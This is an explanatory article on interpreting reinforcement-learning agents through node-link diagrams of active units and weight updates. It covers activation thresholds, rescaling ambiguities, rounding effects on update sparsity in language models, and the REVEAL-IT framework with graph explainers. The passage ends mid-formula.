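# Explaining a reinforcement-learning agent's sub-skills by showing which parts of its network are active

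## The agent, its network and its sub-skills

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment (a game, a simulated kitchen, a power grid), receives a score for the result, and adjusts itself to score higher in future. Many modern agents choose their actions with a neural network, which is a large set of connected units that each do simple arithmetic. The network's behaviour is learned rather than written by hand, and nobody can work it out just by reading the numbers in the trained network. One of the many ways researchers have tried to explain such agents is to draw the network, mark the units that are active during a task and the connections that training changed, and look for parts that several tasks share. They hope these parts correspond to abilities, such as finding an object or opening a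 door, so that a person can see in the drawing what the agent has learned.

### The learning loop

At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot that collects cans. The state is the robot's battery level, high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go home and recharge, and its reward is the number of cans it collects. Searching is a better way to get cans than waiting, but it drains the battery, and if the battery runs out during a search, the robot has to be rescued.

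So the action with the best immediate reward can be a bad choice, which is why the agent aims at the return, the total reward over time. Many algorithms count later rewards for less, by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If the robot collects two cans, then none, then three, and γ is 0.9, its return is 2 + 0 + 0.81 × 3 = 4.43.

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. A policy can be deterministic, with one fixed action for each state, or stochastic, with a probability for each action (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). Agents often see only part of the state, which is called an observation. In *Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development*, Luo, Green and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated drone that saw part of its state through a camera. A network took in the camera image and gave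 probabilities for "left", "forward" and "right", and the drone earned reward by collecting cubes. After each episode (one run from start to finish), the training algorithm adjusted the network's numbers to make the actions that had led to cubes more probable. Adjustments that are too large cause problems. For example, after one drone had some early success going forward and right, training almost eliminated "left" from its choices.

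### Inside the policy network

The policy network is the neural network that turns the agent's observations into a choice of action. Its units are arranged in layers. In a fully connected network, every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, and each connection has a strength, called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation.

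A common choice for that function is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Positive sums pass through unchanged and negative sums become zero. Take a unit with three incoming connections of weight 0.8, −0.6 and 0.3, and a bias of −0.1. If the incoming numbers are 0.5, 1 and 2, the sum is

0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3,

and the activation is 0.3. With the threshold set at zero, this unit is active. Now let the second incoming number rise from 1 to 2. The sum falls to −0.3, ReLU turns it into 0, and the same unit is inactive. Suppose that training then raises the third weight from 0.3 to 0.5, a weight update of 0.2. On the second input the sum becomes 0.1 and the unit is active again.

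A unit's activity is its output for a particular input, and a weight update is the change in a connection between two moments of training, so a drawing that marks both combines two different kinds of fact. The arithmetic also doesn't give a unit a meaning. The unit might respond to microwaves, or to something people have no word for.

Even a small policy network has thousands of connections. Ao, Khan and colleagues (2024) used a network with four layers of 64 units in *REVEAL-IT*, a framework that draws a policy's weight updates and active units in one diagram. Each pair of neighbouring layers has 64 × 64 = 4,096 connections, so the three pairs have 12,288 in total, not counting the connections from the input and to the output.

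Their agent has two such networks, an arrangement known as actor-critic. The actor is the policy network, which chooses the actions. The critic estimates the return to expect from the current state, and this estimate is used in training to measure whether the actor's choice turned out better or worse than expected. During evaluation, when learning is switched off so that researchers can measure the agent's performance, only the actor makes decisions, so Ao and colleagues draw the actor. This is sensible, but it leaves out whatever the critic has learned about which situations are promising.

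Some agents have no separate actor and use the same network to estimate returns and choose actions. A deep Q-network (DQN) outputs an estimated return for each possible action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

### Sub-tasks and sub-skills

Suppose the agent has to heat an egg and put it on the table. A person would break this job into steps. Researchers often use household jobs like this one. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built *ALFWorld*, a simulated household with six types of task, including "Heat & Place". *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning* (2025) lists the steps of that task as finding an object of the right type, picking it up, going to a microwave, heating the object, finding the correct location and putting it there.

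These steps are sub-tasks defined by people, who choose where one ends and the next begins partly for convenience. ALFWorld has a text version, in which "heat egg 1 with microwave 1" is a single command, and a visual version, in which that command stands for several smaller movements. According to *Learning to Reason over Scene Graphs* (2023), picking up an object takes one action in this kind of simulator, whereas heating or cleaning is itself a planning problem. Written instructions are just as uneven. One example in *ALFRED* (2020), the collection of household tasks from which ALFWorld grew, is to rinse a mug and place it in the coffee maker. Turning and walking to the sink is one step in that example, and so is picking up the mug and walking back to the coffee maker.

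A sub-skill is an ability the agent has learned that lets it complete one or more sub-tasks. Sub-skills are not specified in advance, so researchers have to infer them, and they need not match any predefined list of steps. Getting to a chosen spot without bumping into furniture would help with all four steps of the egg task. Opening a door would help with heating the egg, and also with finding it if it is in the fridge. Ao and colleagues give a similar example with two sub-tasks, opening a microwave and taking an apple out of it. Both require the agent to know where the microwave is, but only the second requires it to recognise and locate the apple.

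Success at a sub-task is also weak evidence of a general sub-skill, because the agent may have learned something much narrower, such as a route through one particular kitchen. Shridhar and colleagues therefore tested their agent in both familiar and new rooms, where it completed 19% and 10% of tasks respectively. (This agent learned by imitating an expert rather than from rewards, but the difficulty is the same.) Errors in detecting objects and moving explain some of the failures. When perfect object detection and movement were supplied from outside, the agent completed 37% of tasks in familiar rooms and 26% in new ones, so a gap remained.

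Where would a sub-skill sit in the network? There may be no tidy answer. Luo and colleagues write the aim of training as

θ* = arg max_θ Σ r(s_t, a_t),

where θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network, and r(s_t, a_t) is the reward for taking action a_t in state s_t. In words: find the numbers that bring in the most reward. The formula has no term for which unit does what. If one network keeps a neat group of units for getting around, and another smears the same ability over every layer and mixes it with recognising eggs, and both earn the same return, then this objective gives training no reason to prefer the neat one. A network could also learn to get around twice, once on the way to the microwave and once on the way to the table, with different units each time. From the outside these agents could look identical.

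Ao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers did not know which capabilities correspond to which section of a policy, and they present their diagram as the first confirmation of such a mapping. Judging this claim is easier if we separate three questions that are easily confused in a diagram.

Given a threshold and a set of situations to record, we can measure which units are active while the agent heats the egg. Measurement alone can't show what those units do, since a unit may be active throughout the heating step without contributing to it, or be active in every step of every task. Whether a person can tell any of this from a picture depends on the person as well as the network, so even a perfectly accurate diagram could fail to explain the sub-skill.

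### Other ways to explain an agent

Most explanations of agents don't show the network's units. Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers and found that 176 explain the policy as a whole, 90 the choice of a single action, and only 13 a sequence of actions.

The saliency map is the most popular tool for explaining single actions, with 32 works. It is a heat map over the agent's input image that marks the pixels that mattered most to the agent's choice. One way to make one is to blur each small patch of the image in turn and measure how much the policy's output changes. A saliency map can suggest that the agent relied on the egg, but it does not identify which network units processed the egg, and it only works for agents that take images as input.

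Another 34 works train a surrogate policy, a simpler model that imitates the agent's choices and that people can read instead. Half of these surrogates are decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no tests. A surrogate can be very useful for predicting what the agent will do, but it reveals little about the agent's network, because a tree can match nearly all of the network's actions while computing them differently.

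The visualisations most similar to the node-link diagram are plots of a network's internal states. Saulières found just three works of this type, all on agents that play Atari games. The usual method is to record the network's activations in many situations and arrange the situations on a flat map, with similar ones close together. Luo and colleagues made such maps for their drone, using an algorithm called t-SNE, and coloured each camera image by the action the drone took. The colours mostly formed clusters for a well-trained policy but were scattered for a barely trained one. For the drone that could no longer turn left, the colour for "left" was missing, so an engineer could diagnose the fault from the plot. But each point on the map represents a situation rather than a unit, as a circle in a node-link diagram does, so the map can show that a network treats two situations alike but not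 where in the network this happens.

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, warn that explanations of a "black box" (a model too complicated for any human to understand, or one that its owner keeps secret) can be misleading or false, and they urge people to build readable models from the start. They grant that neural networks currently have an advantage on raw data such as images, but even there they want networks designed to be readable. Saulières lists 54 works that learn a readable policy directly. Twenty of them use a hierarchy, in which each sub-task has its own low-level policy and a high-level policy chooses among them. The designer of such an agent decides in advance roughly where each ability will sit, whereas in a single policy network researchers have to search for the abilities.

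It is mostly unknown how much any of these explanations help the people who read them. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within the field, 55 included a user study.

### Where the drawing style comes from

Ao and colleagues base their diagram on a display from Harley's (2015) *An Interactive Node-Link Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks*. The user draws a digit on a pad, and the screen shows how a network trained to recognise handwriting responds. Each circle is a unit, each line is a connection, and a circle's colour and brightness show the unit's activation. As the user slowly turns a 1 into a 2, the circle for "1" in the top layer fades and the circle for "2" lights up.

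The node-link diagram was already the standard picture of a fully connected network before Harley's work. In the 1990s, the Stuttgart Neural Network Simulator coloured the circles and lines by their values. Harley's new contribution was an interactive diagram of a convolutional network (a type that slides small filters across an image) large enough for a practical job.

Size was the main obstacle. Harley also trained a fully connected network for the display, with layers of 784, 300, 100 and 10 units. It has 266,200 connections, too many to tell apart if they are all drawn. His display hides the connections until the user points at a unit, then shows only those leading into it. This works well for a student inspecting one unit at a time, but it is less helpful to someone looking for a pattern across the whole network, who needs a rule for deciding which connections to draw.

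Harley built the display for students of machine learning, but he tested its speed, not how well it taught. On a desktop computer, the network responded to a pen stroke in 36 milliseconds on average. A randomised trial could have measured whether students understood networks better after using the display, but he left that as a possibility for future work.

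## Measuring which units are active and which connections change

### From a recording to a mark

To find out which units are active during a task, researchers run the trained agent and save every unit's activation at every step. McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues did this in *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* (2021) with a simulated robot arm that had learned to lift an object out of a tray. One of their policy networks had two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output), with 32 and 64 ReLU units. They saved the outputs of the 64-unit layer at each step of three successful episodes. An episode lasted 40 actions, so the recording is a table with up to 120 rows, one per step, and 64 columns, one per unit.

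McInroe and colleagues used their recording to plot how the network arranges situations. Marking units in a diagram requires reducing each column of the recording to "active" or "inactive".

The choice of episodes affects which units appear active. McInroe and colleagues kept only successful episodes, because these cover a wide range of rewards. A unit that becomes active only after the arm has missed the object would appear inactive in these recordings. Their actor and critic share these layers, so a unit may be active because it helps estimate the return, even if it has little effect on the choice of action.

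The usual next step is to average each column, which discards the timing. If one unit outputs 2.0 on one step in every hundred and zero on the rest, and another outputs 0.02 on every step, both have a mean of 0.02, even though the first might be the unit that closes the gripper. Averaging separately over the steps of each sub-task helps, but it requires deciding where each sub-task begins and ends.

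### Three rules for calling a unit active

Under the most lenient rule, a ReLU unit is active if its output is above zero at any recorded step. A stricter rule requires the unit's mean activation to exceed a fixed threshold, such as 0.01. Both rules use only the unit's own activations.

A normalised score compares each unit with the rest of its layer. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced one to study a fault in training, in which more and more units of an Atari-playing agent fall silent. Let m_i be the mean absolute activation of unit i, and let H be the number of units in its layer. The score is

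s_i = m_i / [(m₁ + m₂ + … + m_H) / H],

and a unit is dormant if its score is at or below a cutoff τ.

Take a layer of four units, A to D. Their average is (2.0 + 0.5 + 0.02 + 0) / 4 = 0.63, which gives these results:

| Unit | Mean activation | Ever above zero? | Mean above 0.01? | Normalised score | Score above 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | yes | yes | 3.17 | yes |
| B | 0.5 | yes | yes | 0.79 | yes |
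| C | 0.02 | yes | yes | 0.03 | no |
| D | 0 | no | no | 0 | no |

The same recording therefore yields three active units or two, depending on whether C counts. C's score is about 0.032, so it is dormant with a cutoff of τ = 0.1 and active with τ = 0.025. Sokar and colleagues used both values, as well as τ = 0, and preferred 0.1 for most of their experiments because resetting the units below that cutoff made agents perform better. That is a good reason to use 0.1 when repairing a network, but it doesn't show that 0.1 separates the units that matter to a skill from the rest.

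Sokar and colleagues write in their definition that the scores in a layer sum to 1, but under their formula the scores average 1, so in a four-unit layer they sum to 4. If the scores in a 64-unit layer did sum to 1, a typical unit would score about 0.016, and nearly the whole layer would count as dormant at a cutoff of 0.1.

Other papers define "dormant" differently. The appendix of *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) cites Sokar and colleagues for its count of dormant units, but its formula compares each activation with a small fixed number, such as 10⁻⁵, without dividing by the layer's average. C is active under that rule. A percentage of active units is therefore hard to interpret unless the rule is reported with it.

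With other activation functions, the rules can fail altogether. The sigmoid function outputs a number between 0 and 1, so every sigmoid unit is always above zero. The tanh function outputs a number between −1 and 1. A tanh unit that alternates between 0.9 and −0.9 sends a strong signal, but its mean output is zero, so its activity shows up only in the mean of its absolute values.

### Same behaviour, different brightness

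If a diagram shows each unit's mean activation as brightness, C looks faint beside A. Some of that faintness is an accident of how the network stores its numbers. Multiply C's incoming weights and its bias by 100, and divide its outgoing weights by 100. The sum z that enters C becomes 100z. For any positive number c,

ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z),

so C's activation a also becomes 100 times larger at every step, and its mean rises from 0.02 to 2.0. What each unit in the next layer receives from C is the activation times the outgoing weight w:

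100a × (w / 100) = aw.

This is what it received before. The altered network chooses the same actions in every situation, so no test of the agent's behaviour could distinguish the two versions. But C is now as bright as A. The layer's average has risen to 1.125, C's score is 1.78, and three units instead of two now count as active under the normalised rule.

In the original network, dividing A's incoming weights and bias by 100 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 100 lowers A's mean to 0.02 and the layer's average to 0.135. C's score then rises to 0.02 / 0.135 = 0.15, above the 0.1 cutoff, even though C itself is unchanged.

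Only the above-zero rule is unaffected by this rescaling, because multiplying by a positive number can't change whether an output is above zero. However, it treats an output of 0.0001 the same as an output of 2.0.

Training doesn't deliberately rescale units like this, but the reward doesn't fix a unit's scale, so two training runs could reach the same policy with very different patterns of brightness. Weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls all weights towards zero, discourages the most extreme differences in scale, but it doesn't make brightness a measure of importance.

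### What a thick line can mean

Lines have the same problem as circles, and their thickness is also ambiguous because it could represent at least three quantities. One is the weight w, which stays fixed after training. Another is the contribution, the activation times the weight, which is what the connection delivers for a particular input. The third is the weight update, Δw.

Unit J is the example unit from the previous section, with its bias of −0.1. Its input comes from units X, Y and Z. The last column below shows how the next training step changes each weight.

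| Connection | Activation a | Weight w | Contribution a × w | Update Δw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X to J | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Y to J | 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| Z to J | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The line from X is the thickest in a diagram of weights but the thinnest in a diagram of updates, where the line from Z is the thickest. A diagram of contributions shows the lines from Y and Z as equally thick, even though Y reduces J's activity and Z increases it, so it also needs colour or some other way to show the sign.

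Signs also matter for updates. Y's update of 0.1 weakens the connection by moving its weight from −0.6 to −0.5, but a reader could easily take a thick line to mean that training had strengthened it. Change can also be shown in absolute or relative terms. In relative terms, Z's weight grew by two thirds and X's by about 6%.

Rescaling can distort all three quantities. When C's incoming weights become 100 times larger, so do the contributions that arrive at C, although the contributions that C sends on stay the same. The contribution is still the best choice for showing what the network is doing at a given moment, because the other two quantities don't depend on the current input. However, a large contribution doesn't prove influence on the agent's action, because it can cancel against another one or arrive at a unit that stays off.

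### Why activity and updates go together

The updates in the table follow from the rule that most training algorithms start from. Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, L, which is lower when the network favours actions that turned out well. Write w_ij for the weight from unit i to unit j. The sum that enters unit j is

z_j = Σ_i w_ij a_i + b_j,

where b_j is the bias. To see how the loss reacts to one weight, apply the chain rule:

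∂L/∂w_ij = (∂L/∂z_j) × (∂z_j/∂w_ij) = δ_j × a_i.

Here δ_j is ∂L/∂z_j, the rate at which the loss changes as j's sum changes. The gradient for the weight w_ij is a_i δ_j. Plain gradient descent changes the weight by Δw_ij = −η a_i δ_j, where the learning rate η is a small number that sets the step size. In the table, η is 0.1 and δ_J is −1, so each update is a tenth of the sending unit's activation.

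If unit i outputs zero, its outgoing weights don't change. The receiving unit has to be on as well. For a ReLU unit,

δ_j = ReLU′(z_j) × Σ_k w_jk δ_k,

where the sum runs over the units k that j feeds into. ReLU′, the slope of ReLU, is 1 when the sum is positive and 0 when it is negative. (At exactly zero, programs normally use 0.) When Y's activation rises from 1 to 2, J's sum falls to −0.3 and J switches off, as in the previous section. Then δ_J becomes zero, and all three connections stay as they are, even if the agent's action was terrible.

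Each training step combines many inputs, so a connection between two ReLU units can get a gradient only if both units were active together on at least one of those inputs. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* that a whole unit in a plain ReLU network gets no gradient if it outputs zero on every input.

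Thick update lines around bright units in a diagram are therefore weak evidence that training has built up a region for the task. The arithmetic of the updates produces much of that overlap whatever the agent has learned, and a network trained on meaningless rewards would show it too. *REVEAL-IT* draws updates and active units together, so it needs more than overlap to support a claim about sub-skills. It would help to compare the updates with what activity alone would predict, for example by testing whether training on the microwave sub-task changed connections around "microwave" units more than connections around equally active units elsewhere.

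Active units can still have connections that hardly change. In an actor-critic agent, the size of the update depends on δ, which measures how far the outcome differed from the critic's estimate. Once the agent opens the microwave reliably and the critic expects it to, δ is close to zero, so a well-practised ability can show up as bright units with thin lines. The two measurements also usually come from different times. Evaluation shows the activity of the finished network, while the updates reflect what was active in earlier versions of it.

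### Momentum, weight decay and other complications

Most training programs modify the plain gradient step. A popular choice is Adam, which keeps a running average m of past gradients, known as momentum, and a running average v of their squares. It changes each weight by

Δw = −η × m / (√v + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v removes much of the difference in size between gradients. On the first step, after a standard correction for the missing history, m/√v is 1 or −1 for every connection that has a gradient. X, Y and Z would each get an update of 0.1 instead of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and a diagram of that step would give them equal lines.

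Momentum also keeps a unit's incoming weights changing after the unit switches off. With Adam's usual settings, each step keeps 90% of the previous m, the running average of the gradient. If unit J switches off and stays off, its incoming weights still change at about a third of their former speed ten steps later.

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, regardless of activity. If the fraction is 0.001%, a weight of 2.0 between two permanently silent units falls to about 1.81 after 10,000 steps. The total update over training is −0.19, almost as large as the one for Z. A diagram of total change would therefore show a thick line between two units that were never active.

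Rescaling also affects updates. In the version of the network with a brighter unit C, plain gradient descent makes the updates to C's outgoing weights 100 times larger, because C's activation is 100 times larger. It makes the updates to C's incoming weights 100 times smaller, because the gradient reaches C through smaller outgoing weights. Two networks that behaved identically before the update would therefore produce very different update diagrams.

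Liu and colleagues respond to the weaknesses of activation scores by measuring gradients instead. Their score has the same form as the one from Sokar and colleagues, but with the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the unit's activation in place of the activation itself. They argue that activations mislead in three kinds of network:

- networks whose layers have several branches that merge, since the merged output hides what each branch contributed
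- networks with activation functions other than ReLU
- networks that normalise their layers, which rescales every unit's output

One experiment compared the activation and gradient scores on a simulated dog learning to walk, using a network with branches and normalisation. Resetting according to the activation score reset many units that had large gradients and could still learn, and missed many that could not. Removing the units that the gradient score identified as inactive barely reduced the agent's performance. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a unit as silent only if both its activation and its gradient are zero.

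The gradient is probably the better measure for keeping an agent learning, but it is less suitable for explaining a finished agent. An essential unit can have almost no gradient because the agent has nothing left to correct. Rescaling affects the gradient score too, since making C's activation 100 times larger makes its gradient 100 times smaller.

### How few weights change in language models

The largest networks people now train with reinforcement learning are language models, which have billions of connections. A language model acts by choosing the next word or word fragment. It first learns from a huge collection of text, and reinforcement learning then adjusts it in a stage called fine-tuning.

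Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Across seven training algorithms and ten models, reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning on example answers, without rewards, left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

If this reading of the numbers is right, a diagram of updates would be mostly blank, and the few remaining lines might show where the new ability is located. Mukherjee and colleagues offer some support for this. They retrained the starting model, allowing only the weights that had changed in the first run to change. On a set of mathematics problems, the restricted model scored 72.2% and the original run 69.8%. In another experiment, two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their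 changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance.

But Mukherjee and colleagues found the changed weights spread over nearly all the weight matrices in similar proportions, so a person couldn't point to one region that changed. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports a somewhat different pattern, with most updates in the middle layers, and finds that the share of changed weights grows as training goes on.

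Comparing the weights only before and after training can also miss changes made in between. In one training run that Mukherjee and colleagues followed, 72% of the weights never changed, 20% ended up with new values, and 8% changed but returned to their original values, so a before-and-after diagram would not show that 8%.

### Rounding hides small updates

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning leaves so many weights unchanged because the model trains mostly on text close to what it would have written anyway, so little needs to change. However, their models stored weights in bfloat16, a compact number format that keeps only 8 significant binary digits. Around 0.75, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.004 apart, so adding an update of 0.00001 to a weight of 0.75 gives a result that rounds back to 0.75.

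Many training programs guard against this by keeping a master copy of the weights in float32, a format with much smaller gaps between values. The master copy accumulates the small updates, while the model computes with a rounded copy. In the rounded copy, the weight of 0.75 then stays the same for about 195 training steps and changes on the next, if all the updates have the same sign.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested the effect of rounding by repeating their training in float32. The new models performed the same as the originals, but the sparsity (the large share of unchanged weights) was gone. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) examined single training steps. About 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 weights did not change, so rounding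 hid almost all of the changes that the training algorithm computed.

The clearest figures come from Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, who measured the same training run of a 30-billion-weight model in four number formats:

| Number format | Share of weights that changed at an average step |
|---|---|
| float32 | 99.46% |
| float16 | 2.43% |
| bfloat16 | 0.61% |
| FP8 | 0.07% |

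The training was the same in every row, so the number format alone determines whether a diagram of one step would be solid black or nearly empty. The bfloat16 figures are much lower than the 4% to 31.5% that Mukherjee and colleagues found because they cover single steps, and changes add up over a whole run.

The learning rate also matters, because larger steps are more likely to survive rounding. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, trained small language models to imitate larger ones, and varied the learning rate separately from the source of the training text. At the lower learning rate, 85% to 90% of weights stayed within a millionth of their starting value, compared with 52% to 60% at a rate five times higher. Whether the small model trained on its own text or its teacher's made little difference, and the teacher's text left at least as many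 weights unchanged in every matched comparison. This is evidence against the explanation from Mukherjee and colleagues, although imitation is a different setting from learning by reward. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also finds that the share of changed bfloat16 weights grows roughly in line with the learning rate until it levels off.

Small updates can matter even when rounding hides them. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, studied two robot policies that learn from demonstrations. The training software stores most of their trainable weights in bfloat16 with no float32 master copy, by default for one policy and under the user guide's settings for the other. Any update smaller than 1/512 of the weight is then lost for good. For one of these policies, keeping the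 weights in float32 raised the success rate from 59.3% to 69.5% at the usual learning rate, and from 4.3% to 49.3% at a rate ten times lower. Together, the lost updates made up much of what the robot needed to learn, so a diagram that leaves out all the thin lines could likewise omit a good part of a skill. Robot policies trained by reinforcement learning lose updates too. In *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026), around 12% to 13% of the trainable blocks of weights never changed in bfloat16, compared with 1.4% in a trial with a float32 master copy.

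### Is there a real pattern under the rounding?

Rounding may not be the whole explanation. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, first corrected the measurement. Mukherjee and colleagues had counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 10⁻⁵, which is too coarse for very small weights. A weight that goes from 0.0001 to 0.000105 has changed by 5%, about ten bfloat16 steps, but would still count as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues used a tolerance proportional to the weight, which in effect checks whether the stored number is exactly the same. On a newer set of models, reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged. Most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate, as expected if rounding causes it.

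Zhu and colleagues also found that the visible updates fell in similar places across five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in at least one. In one block of layers, this ratio was between 0.55 and 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 for random placement. The difference was modest but appeared in every type of weight matrix they checked. They argue that rounding alone can't produce this overlap, because the training software kept its running averages and sums in float32. In their view, training consistently makes only tiny changes in some parts of the network, and rounding then makes those parts look unchanged.

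Some of the pattern comes from rounding. Stored values are spaced more closely for small weights, so a smaller update is enough to change them. Zhu and colleagues found that the changed weights included more small ones than chance would predict. A diagram of changes in stored weights will therefore tend to highlight connections that would look thin in a diagram of the weights themselves.

To find out where the rest of the pattern comes from, they scrambled the weights of two layers without changing the model's behaviour, much like the rescaling of unit C but more thoroughly, and trained the model again. The overlap with the original run fell to chance in the scrambled layers but stayed high in all the others. Which weights training changes therefore depends on how a layer's weights encode what it does, so two networks with the same skills can show their updates in different places.

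## REVEAL-IT: one diagram of updates and activity

REVEAL-IT combines the two measurements from the previous section in one node-link diagram. Lines show weight updates, and red circles show the units that are active when the agent performs a sub-task. A second neural network uses the record of updates to predict which sub-tasks the agent would gain most from practising, and training then concentrates on those. Ao and colleagues report large improvements from this, which they treat as evidence that their explanations capture how the agent learns.

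### Why the agent practises sub-tasks

REVEAL-IT's main test is ALFWorld, the simulated household. It has 120 rooms, a quarter of them kitchens. Shridhar and colleagues set up 3,553 training tasks, 140 test tasks in familiar rooms and 134 in new rooms. Researchers still use it. In *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026), a home-robot agent acts in the text version using ten types of command, including "open", "heat" and "go to".

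Reinforcement learning struggles in ALFWorld without help. A task can take a human expert more than 30 steps, and if the reward comes only at the end, an untrained agent almost never earns one. Shridhar and colleagues tried reinforcement learning in the text version, where their agent had to write each command word by word. They estimated the probability of producing a valid ten-word command by chance at about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The agent made no meaningful progress, and they switched to training it to imitate an expert.

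Ao and colleagues have the agent practise sub-tasks instead, such as "open microwave 1". This makes rewards much easier to reach, but someone or something has to decide which sub-tasks to practise and when. The order matters because an agent that can't find an apple gains little from practising how to heat one.

### The training loop

Training runs in rounds, and each round has six steps:

1. Choose a sequence of sub-tasks. With a small probability ε the choice is random, and otherwise it follows the current predictions of how much the agent will improve.
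2. Let the agent practise each sub-task, and update its policy with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm.
3. Compare the weights before and after, and save the differences as a graph.
4. Evaluate the new policy and calculate how much it has improved.
5. Train a "predictor" to estimate that improvement from the graph.
6. Train the explainer to split the graph into an important part and the rest.

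The improvement in step 4 is the learning progress, P:

P(task, π_t) = R(task, π_t) − R(task, π_{t−1}),

where π_t is the new policy, π_{t−1} is the old one, and R is the return that a policy can expect on the sub-task. Suppose the return is 1 for opening the microwave and 0 for failing. If the agent's success rate rises from 30% to 45%, P is 0.15.

P is close to zero for a sub-task the agent has mastered or one that is still far too hard. Favouring sub-tasks with high P therefore directs practice to those the agent is currently getting better at. The idea comes from curriculum learning, the study of what order to train things in, and it makes sense even without the diagram.

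However, P is noisy because it is the difference between two estimates. If each success rate in the example came from 20 evaluation episodes, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.15, as large as the improvement. The predictor is trained to minimise the squared error between its estimate and the measured P, so its training targets include this noise.

The predictor's early estimates are also poor because it has seen few examples, so Ao and colleagues choose sub-tasks at random at first and rely on the predictor more as data accumulates. They acknowledge that stable combined training is hard to guarantee in theory, but point out that curriculum learning often works this way.

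Choosing sub-tasks may not require a graph. Step 4 already measures progress on every sub-task the agent has practised, so a much simpler program could favour the sub-tasks with the highest recent P. Comparing the results of the two methods would show how much the record of weight updates contributes.

### How a neural network reads a graph

REVEAL-IT represents the policy network as a graph, which is a set of points joined by lines. Each point is a unit of the network and each line is a connection. The data attached to them are the absolute sizes of the weight updates, so the graph doesn't show whether training strengthened or weakened a connection.

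The predictor is a graph neural network, a type of network that takes graphs as input. It keeps a list of numbers for each point and revises these lists by message passing. Each point sends a message along each of its lines, combines the messages it receives, and uses the result to revise its numbers.

Unit J from the previous section has updates of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 on its connections from X, Y and Z. In a simple example, X starts with the number 1, Y with 2, Z with 1 and J with 0.35. Each message is the sender's number times the size of the update on the connection. J receives 0.05, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to 0.45. If the rule is to average J's old number with this sum, its new number is 0.4.

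After one round, J's number depends on J's neighbours. After two, it also depends on their neighbours, and so on. A real graph neural network uses longer lists of numbers and learns its own rules for sending, combining and revising them. Here, it uses the final lists to predict P.

Graph neural networks are popular for molecules, where much of the information lies in which atoms are bonded. The connections in a fully connected policy network are always the same, so all the information about what the agent has just learned has to come from the sizes of the updates.

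### Explainers for graphs

A graph neural network is as hard to read as any other, so researchers developed explainers for it. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, presented the first general one. Given a single prediction, their method looks for a small part of the graph, G_S, that is enough to produce the same prediction. It does this by maximising the mutual information

MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = G_S),

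where Y is the prediction and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term doesn't depend on G_S, so the method tries to make the second term small. In other words, the graph neural network should be as certain as possible of its prediction when it sees only G_S.

There are too many possible selections of connections to check each one. For the 12,288 connections between the layers of REVEAL-IT's actor, the number of selections has 3,700 digits. GNNExplainer instead gives each connection a mask value between 0 and 1, adjusts all the values together by gradient descent, and penalises large selections. It then removes the connections whose values fall below a threshold.

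GNNExplainer has to repeat this for every prediction. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, introduced PGExplainer, which trains one explainer network on many graphs and can then explain new ones without further training. The explainer looks at the numbers that the graph neural network has computed for the two ends of a line and gives the line a score ω. The probability of keeping the line is

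e^ω / (1 + e^ω),

so a score of 2 means an 88% chance and a score of −2 a 12% chance. The method draws a random selection of lines with these probabilities, shows it to the graph neural network, and measures how far the prediction has moved. The measure is the cross-entropy

−Σ_c P(c | whole graph) × log P(c | selected part),

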